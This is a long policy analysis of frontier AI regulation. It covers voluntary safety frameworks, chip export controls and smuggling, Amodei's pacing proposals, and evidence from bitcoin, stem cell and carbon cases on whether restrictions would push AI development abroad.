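Safety policies have already spread among AI companies. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023, having developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop such policies, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) traces the promise to Anthropic's policy and similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories listed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) include France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.

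The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites later frameworks from Amazon, Cohere in Canada, NAVER in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so at least four of the 16 had not. These policies also influenced binding rules in California, New York and the EU, where they shaped the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Before California passed its law, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that strong safety standards could make the country more competitive.

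The promise to stop has held up less well than the practice of writing a plan. Anthropic once pledged to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but now promises to delay only under certain conditions, such as having a significant lead. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to such documents, records that the company also dropped a commitment on deleting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When the company revised its policy in May 2025, outside observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no outside body could object or demand reasons. California's law requires publication, and a company cannot drop that duty by editing its own policy. But the law covers reporting and gives the state no authority to decide whether a company may release a model.

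### The safety institutes

Governments copied one another in a similar way. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own at the AI Safety Summit that month. Japan followed in early 2024. The Seoul Declaration called for a larger international network of institutes, though China did not sign it.

The two pioneers then changed their institutes' priorities. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Both still test models despite these changes. But a government that copies an institution can later change its purpose. Neither institute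 had the power to restrict a model, even before the changes.

### Would others copy a heavy rule?

Opponents can fairly object that the companies and governments in these examples gave up little by publishing plans and setting up testing bodies. None of this shows that China would copy an American cap on capability, and Anthropic withdrew the only promise that demanded much, its pledge to pause.

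Supporters can reply that light rules prepare for strict ones, because a government needs tests and reports before it can enforce a limit. They can also point to costly rules that spread in other fields, such as those on ozone-depleting chemicals. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2023) studied carbon pricing, which makes polluters pay for their emissions. *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, on climatechange.ie, summarises their finding that when one country adopts carbon pricing, countries connected to it by geography, trade or international organisations become more likely to do so. In their simulations, the resulting cuts abroad could exceed those at home. But a government can adopt a carbon price and set it low, and it could likewise copy a capability limit but set it above anything its own developers can build.

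## The middle position: restraint at home with allied control of AI chips

A rival can exploit another country's restraint only if it has the computing power to catch up. Some people who want a capability limit but doubt that China would copy one therefore propose combining restraint at home with control of the inputs to frontier AI. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and a few companies in the United States and friendly countries supply nearly all of them. Each step in this supply chain is a chokepoint, because the few who control it can deny others access. The United States and its allies could thus slow their own AI development and hold China back at the same time, without a global treaty.

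### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Dario Amodei came to this position recently. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January he still thought a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were not enough, though they had seemed to be all that was possible. His September essay proposed three steps:

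1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside experts the same continuing access as employees. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Coordination among democracies: their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

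The steps need not come in this order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centers outside China. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which is plausible only if something also slows China.

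### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. The government can block a release or a training run through a defined procedure.
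3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
4. A speed limit makes companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. An agency blocks models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. He came to prefer thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The second and fifth principles together go further than any law now in force, and Parekh points out that they come close to a licence to train.

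The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human help. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the wait may grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer almost absurdly small and compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car.

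Hours after Amodei published his proposal, OpenAI's leaders published one calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that the company had paused training of its most capable models in September. But their proposal includes no waiting period, government role or enforcement, so a company could abandon it whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

### Should the leader set the pace?

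Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects that he wants to set the pace of a race that his own company, Anthropic, is winning. The rules Amodei favours would make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already has. He also wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Anthropic can withdraw access from an evaluator it has invited, and the evaluator may hope for a much better-paid job there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

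The November proposals partly answer this, since they ask for a law and for an agency that can stop a training run. METR, which supplies Anthropic's evaluators, has also published a finding relevant to the danger, which is that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But one publication is weak evidence of independence. Even with a law, Anthropic would still have an interest in the details, including the chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. That interest is a reason for legislators to get their evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong.

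### Chips for Peace and a treaty on chips

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, set out an allied plan in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. Control of chips serves the third commitment, and the shared benefits give outsiders a reason to join.

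Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further in *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. He also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

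Under Belfield's agreement, China could get chips by adopting adequate rules and letting inspectors check compliance. Amodei would keep the export controls even while the United States and China coordinate on safety. This would protect the American lead better but give China less reason to restrain itself, since restraint would not get it any chips.

### Who can deny what to whom

| Step | Main suppliers | Who can deny it |
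|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google, all American | United States |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan; United States, through American tools |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | South Korea; United States |
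| Cloud rental | American cloud companies and data centers in many countries | United States, through licences for the chips; the host country |

The United States appears in every row because it claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American equipment, so it follows American rules on which Chinese customers it may serve. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories therefore have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips.

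The United States cannot make a frontier chip alone either. In principle the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could make their cooperation depend on American restraint. None has tried, and all three rely on the United States for their security.

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and it announced sweeping export controls on them in October 2025. After Trump and Xi met that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States did the same with a rule extending export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The allies can therefore maintain their chip controls only as long as they can bear the loss of what China withholds in return.

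### The controls since October 2022

The United States introduced its main export controls on 7 October 2022. They barred sales to China of advanced chipmaking equipment and Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that just met the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was even weaker. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

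The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 but only about $50 million in the quarter to October, after Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

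Smuggling has been substantial. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman, in *No Red Flags* (2026), conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

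Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of the gap arises because China counts where a product was made and Taiwan counts where it was first shipped. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. In December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told two House committees that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, reversing his earlier denials, according to a Bloomberg report that Parekh cites.

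Chinese production is growing from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model in 2026, each somewhat weaker than the Nvidia chip that the United States barred in 2022. If these figures are roughly right, smuggling has given China more computing power than Huawei produces in a year.

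Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips legally in other countries, especially Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still build a data center inside the United States and use it from abroad.

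The rule could slow the Chinese developer Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. The forecast comes from people whose company would benefit if the rule were softened.

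On 3 December Congress was still considering stricter chip export controls for the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three measures that Amodei supports. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

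After four years, the controls have slowed Chinese developers but not stopped them. Brookings places the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. It attributes Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power to both export controls and a lack of capital, though nobody has cleanly separated the two causes. In 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025).

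### Does the extra time go into safety?

The two-country game from the case against acting alone shows a difficulty. When A slowed to a speed of 3.3 and B responded freely, A's payoff fell from 12.5 to 8. Now suppose chip controls prevent B from going faster than 4.

| Situation | A's speed | B's speed | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chooses alone, no controls | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
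| Controls on B, A restrains itself | 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| Controls on B, A does what suits it best | 5.3 | 4 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 10.2 |

With the controls in place, A can restrain its own AI development and still be better off than with neither policy. But it gains more from the controls alone, because B's slower pace makes extra speed less dangerous for A. Since the controls give A no reason to choose restraint, A has to bind itself by law or its allies have to insist on it.

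Policy so far resembles the bottom row. The export controls are binding, while the White House accord and Anthropic's waiting period are voluntary. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, presents the November rule as a way to protect American technology and national security, and doesn't mention slowing down at home. Before September 2026, American companies used the time the controls gave them mainly to build stronger models.

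A serious speed limit would also depend heavily on the controls. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that it will take six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Parekh reports that Amodei himself thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. The actual delay would be shorter than the total wait, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Even so, the limit could use up the whole lead unless the controls also delayed each Chinese generation by a month or two. If Moonshot's forecast is right, the controls would delay each generation by about six months.

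### Will the allies stay?

The burden on allied companies is considerable. China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's sales in 2024, mostly of older machines that the MATCH Act would restrict further. The November rule puts new demands on Malaysia, Singapore and other friendly countries but exempts many American-owned buyers there, so their governments could reasonably see it as favouring American business.

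Washington's policy reversals also weaken the alliance. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that if the United States might trade its controls away in a deal with Beijing, allies have less reason to cooperate and companies have more reason to keep their Chinese customers. If the Dutch government gives up ASML's sales this year, it may see Nvidia selling to the same customers the next. Allies have nonetheless kept the most important control, on extreme ultraviolet machines, through several changes of government since 2019. They are probably more reliable at controlling a short list of critical equipment than everything Washington might add to it.

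### China's response

Controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Reuters, in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025), reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine but had not yet made usable chips with it. The government aimed to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022, so the controls caused only part of this effort. But they guaranteed Huawei the business of customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. If the estimates are right, the chokepoint in lithography will last some years and then weaken, and the allies have to use the time before that happens.

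The controls also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, found it hostile to ask China to cooperate while trying to widen the American lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as humans will win everything, a belief that leaves little room for an agreement.

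A Toda Peace Institute essay objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules that reach beyond a group of democracies. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body with the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. That would answer the complaint that the allies are judging their own case, but it would also mean waiting for universal agreement, which the middle position was meant to avoid.

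Still, the controls have not ruled out all cooperation. While they were in force, the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents during Xi's state visit in September 2026. But a hotline doesn't require either side to give anything up. China might find it much harder to accept a limit on training that froze its disadvantage in chips, unless it could earn access to them, as Belfield proposes.

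The next year or two should provide better evidence. If the November rule works, the time between major Chinese releases will grow relative to American ones. American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs could have the same effect, however. If Chinese schedules do not change, smuggling and Huawei's chips have made up for the restricted chips, and the allies cannot safely slow down much. If China slows and the United States still passes no binding limit, the controls will have protected the American lead without making American developers more careful.

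## Would AI development move abroad?

A rule on frontier AI can send work abroad in three ways. A developer may relocate, taking its staff, models and computing power to another country. It may stay but put new investment, such as its next data center or research team, elsewhere. Even if no company moves, foreign rivals may expand to do the work that restricted companies give up.

Counting all investment that moves abroad can overstate how much AI development escapes American regulation, because the United States can bind an American company wherever it trains its models. Work moved to a data center in Abu Dhabi may still be within reach of American law. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies two particularly important unknowns, whether a laboratory could really move and how far American rules would follow it, and its author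 asks readers for answers.

### What holds an American developer in place

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the most detailed answer on relocation. It argues that a company could escape US government control only by moving its chips, employees, money and models, and that the president could stop the move without asking Congress.

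Most AI chips are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, citing the same research, reported that the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The US government can forbid owners from moving controlled chips abroad, because taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if it isn't sold.

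A company could hardly move its chips in secret. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. Its central estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. A company that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them. The US government could press manufacturers to refuse its orders, as it already does with many Chinese customers. Chips were also scarce, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on new computing power that year.

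Money also ties frontier developers to the United States. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an unusual threat from abroad can freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. If a president used these powers against a developer that had moved abroad, any bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to avoid the company, which might be unable to pay its staff. Frontier developers also depend heavily on outside investors. By March 2026 Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, and Axios judged that a contract dispute with the Pentagon was enough to put that money at risk.

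Staff are the hardest asset for a government to keep in the country, since they can resign and emigrate. Redwood Research replies that what they know is probably too little to let them compete with the companies they left, and that taking the models with them would be a crime.

### Where the argument is weakest

Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where each company's computing takes place. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers rent their chips. They could switch to a cloud company abroad without shipping anything, so the ban on exporting chips is less of an obstacle for them. But they would find little to rent outside the United States and China. If the United States has 72 percent of the computing power and China has 10, all other countries together have about 18, and American cloud companies own much of that.

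The emergency law also has a gap, because it exempts "informational materials". Two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against the video app TikTok, and a departing company could argue that it covers model weights. But export controls rest on a separate law, and the Commerce Department applied them without difficulty to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

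Redwood Research also has to assume that the president would want the company to stay. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon came closest to testing that assumption. After Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, the mayor of London wrote to invite it to the city, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. AI News describes a more modest effort by the British government to expand Anthropic's presence in Britain, where it had about 200 employees, and perhaps to list its shares in London. Anthropic never tried to leave the United States, so we don't know whether Washington would have stopped it.

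### Data centers in the Gulf

Gradual diversion is harder to stop than a sudden departure because the government may favour it. Washington could approve a shift through a series of licences even if it would forbid a company from moving all at once. Redwood Research expects a backlash even if a company moves its data centers abroad gradually, but Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft then committed $15.2 billion to the Emirates and xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, though Latitude Media reported in spring 2026 that all of these projects were still under construction.

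*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years and found that how quickly a site could open mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. A typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A site in the Emirates is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, which ranks second. A one-year delay would take $543 million off the value of an American site, which is about $10 billion, and drop the United States to fifth. Doubling electricity prices would reduce the site's value by less.

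These figures are tentative, and 100 megawatts is now small for frontier training. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found similar total costs in the two countries, but left out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. If speed matters as much as the model suggests, local bans on construction would push investment abroad more than a safety rule on AI models would. A company that must delay a new AI model for three months can still use its chips to serve customers with the old one.

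War has made the Gulf a less attractive place to build data centers. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war that caused a year's delay and raised building and insurance costs would leave a site in the Emirates 7.8 percent less valuable than an American one. But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks it was wrong to pronounce the region's ambitions dead.

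A data center in the Gulf would weaken an American rule only if the host government could shield the developer from it. Brookings warns that host states may gain leverage over American decisions once large clusters are on their soil, since moving them back would be very expensive. But CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* points out that the Gulf states need American chips. Washington could make compliance with its safety rules a condition of every chip licence. If it doesn't, Gulf data centers become the most likely way for an American developer to get around a limit at home.

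### Could foreign rivals fill the gap?

If the United States cut its AI computing by a quarter, the world total would fall by 18 percent. To replace all of that, China would have to raise its own computing from 10 to 28 percent of today's world total, nearly threefold. Chinese chipmakers cannot supply that much soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only around 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

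This calculation may be too comforting, because Chinese developers have built models close to the frontier with far less computing than the Americans. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they could greatly increase their research budgets by winning even a modest share of the American firms' business. Because anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on American chips, China's shortage of computing slows the training of new models much more than it limits the use of existing ones abroad.

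### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining shows how fast a computing industry can move when nobody stops it. Miners use specialised chips to compete to add entries to bitcoin's ledger, for which they receive new coins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate where the machines are using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners.

Rauchs (2021) found in *Geographic shift* that China's share of the Bitcoin network's computing power had peaked at 75.5 percent in September 2019. When the Chinese government banned mining in June 2021, the network's total computing power fell by 38 percent, roughly China's share at the time. China's reported share dropped to zero in July and August. Between April and August, the American share rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent. The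 network's total had almost fully recovered by December and reached a new high in February 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

At face value, the leakage rate was about 100 percent within eight months, though some of the increase abroad would have happened anyway because American mining was already growing quickly before the ban. Some miners also stayed in China, which suddenly reappeared in the data in September 2021 with 22 percent of the total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers think many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign proxy servers to disguise their location, and stopped hiding it as they grew more confident. In January 2022 China still had 21 percent.

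Bitcoin mining, like frontier AI, needs specialised chips and cheap power, but it is much more mobile. A miner can ship machines in a container, plug them in at any warehouse and start earning, with few staff and no customers to keep. The Chinese government wanted the industry gone and let the machines leave, whereas the US government would probably stop AI chips from leaving. The bitcoin network also pays out a fixed number of new coins each day, so when Chinese miners switched off, miners elsewhere automatically earned more and had a reason to expand. Foreign AI developers would gain some customers if American ones slowed down, but they would not automatically receive all of the lost income.

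The Chinese miners who covertly resumed operations hid in small, scattered sites, some of them off the grid. A frontier training run is much harder to hide because it normally needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips in one place. But regulators enforcing a rule with a low threshold would have to find smaller operations.

### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to work on new ones. Using publication and citation data, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* that American research output in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below what it would have been without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those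 who worked with partners abroad.

Frontier AI resembles this case in that a few elite groups do the leading work in a country that is ahead. The recovery also suggests that leakage can occur without anyone relocating, when researchers at home contribute to work that foreign partners carry out under laxer rules. But Bush withheld public money and left the research legal. Private investors fund frontier AI, and a binding limit would apply regardless of who paid, so American developers could not recover simply by finding another funder. The study measures the American shortfall, not how much research abroad grew because of it, so it cannot provide a leakage rate.

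### Carbon and other pollution

Most estimates of leakage rates come from climate economists. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies that simulated carbon policies adopted by only some countries. Without border measures, simulated leakage was typically between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage in trade data after the EU introduced its carbon market and found no evidence of it in manufacturing, though permits were cheap at the time and many firms received them free.

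A few models give far higher rates. Babiker (2005) assumed that energy-intensive industries have large economies of scale and sell products that customers regard as interchangeable, and got rates of up to 130 percent, high enough for climate policy to raise world emissions. Both assumptions fit AI at least partly, because a large developer spreads the cost of training over millions of users and many customers can easily switch models.

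Research on the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with laxer ones, also finds real but limited effects. Hanna (2010) found that after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, regulated American multinationals increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, but did not especially favour developing countries. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) suggest that such effects are small on average because the industries that pay most to control pollution tend to be the hardest to move.

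A frontier data center is as hard to move as a cement works, but its product is much easier to export. Cement is expensive to ship, so foreign producers cannot easily take over local customers. AI services can be delivered across borders almost instantly and at almost no cost. The carbon figures are therefore probably a fair guide to how many American developers would relocate, but they probably underestimate how much foreign rivals would grow.

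Carbon policy also leaks through the price of fuel. When some countries burn less oil, the price falls and others burn more. The same could happen with chips, because factories cannot quickly change how many they make. Any chips that American developers stopped buying would go to someone else, and whether that included China would depend on export controls. This would happen only if a rule reduced American demand for chips. If developers used their spare chips to serve customers, few would be left for foreign buyers.

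If AI training moved abroad at the average carbon rate of 14 percent, foreign training would have to be about seven times as dangerous as American training for a US limit to raise total risk. At the bitcoin rate of 100 percent, it would only have to be slightly more dangerous. For the next few years, the rate under a US limit would probably be much closer to carbon's, because the US government controls access to the chips a rival would need. That could change once China makes enough of its own.

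### Governments competing over rules

Leakage also depends on how governments and companies respond to one another. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game. Within one country, the government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate the evasion or enforce the law more strictly, for example by extending it to conduct abroad. Companies can then withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

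When many countries play at once, the game can end in four ways, each with different consequences for leakage.

| Outcome | How it comes about | What it would mean for leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries regulate separately and tolerate some evasion | Some work goes to laxer countries |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so expensive that governments align their rules | Companies gain little by moving |
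| Brussels effect | Companies apply one large market's strict rules everywhere | Moving doesn't help a company that still sells there |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own systems, and companies build separate products or leave markets | Each rule stops at the border, and protected rivals grow |

Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies. In their view, countries will guard their independence over computing infrastructure and training data, where they think it matters most, and align their rules where doing so benefits them. They read Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew Biden's AI safety measures, as an invitation for companies to shift their operations to the United States.

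The game contains no quantities, so it can't be used to predict how much AI development would move, but it shows how the possibility of leaving can weaken a rule even if everyone stays. Companies threaten to leave for another jurisdiction, and a government that fears losing them may write the rule they want. If Redwood Research is right, Congress can safely ignore such threats from American frontier developers. Neither a single US state nor the EU can stop a company from leaving, and a later section covers the threats companies have made there.

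### Which kind of leakage to expect, and where

If the United States restricted frontier AI, development would most plausibly move abroad through the growth of foreign rivals. Companies would find it almost impossible to relocate against the government's wishes, and American law can still reach investment diverted overseas as long as Washington attaches conditions to its chip licences. If foreign developers' training runs grew faster in the two years after a binding American limit than the earlier trend and China's own chip production would predict, that would suggest the limit had helped foreign rivals grow. If an American company carried out a frontier training run at an overseas site not covered by the limit, that would show that diverted investment was a bigger problem than it now appears.

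The EU has more reason to worry about diverted investment. It had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the single site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Slow grid connections and permits explain much of this, and the gap opened well before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in August 2026. To find out whether the Act makes it worse, researchers could compare the growth of data centers and research jobs in the EU with their growth in Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the Act. Wages and power prices differ a good deal between these places, so researchers should compare changes since before 2026, not levels. If growth in the EU drops behind the other two from 2027 on, and shifts in wages, power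 prices or grid delays don't explain it, the Act is a likely cause.

AI development could realistically move out of a small country, because a multinational can transfer a team to another of its offices. Google DeepMind could move researchers from London to California without shipping chips or breaking export laws. The country would lose jobs and expertise, while total frontier development would hardly change. Britain could easily measure these moves by having developers report each year how many research staff they employ in Britain and abroad, starting before any limit takes effect.

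## Which rules push development abroad: disclosure duties compared with capability limits

An AI rule gives a company reason to leave a country only if the compliance costs it would avoid over the life of the rule exceed the cost of leaving. If complying costs $2 million and moving costs $1 billion, the company stays even if moving would free it from the rule completely. If complying costs $3 billion but the rule covers everyone who sells in the country, a company that moves and keeps its customers there avoids none of that cost. It could give up those customers, but the lost sales would then add to the cost of leaving.

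The same test works for a single investment, such as a data center. *L* is then much smaller, because the company only has to pick another site. The test doesn't cover the growth of foreign rivals, which depends on how much a rule slows the companies that stay.

### The cost in money

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, partly citing a consultancy. Published estimates of compliance costs are tiny by comparison.

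The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), the main estimate for the EU, found that compliance would add 1.34 percent (about €0.8 million) to the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and 0.07 percent (about €1.4 million) for a model trained with 10²⁶. The estimate assumes five extra staff for three to five months, an outside evaluation that the model fails the first time, and a quality management system. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and it costed a draft by the European Parliament, not the code of practice that developers now follow. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for the code. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than 1 percent of the investment in the larger model.

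The main American estimate of compliance costs comes from an opponent of regulation. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. They answered 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, the first year would cost at most about $840,000. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law was. The draft required regular outside audits, so a disclosure duty alone should cost less. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* used the same method on a federal reporting rule. The chatbots estimated 280 to 1,140 hours, compared with the government's 333.

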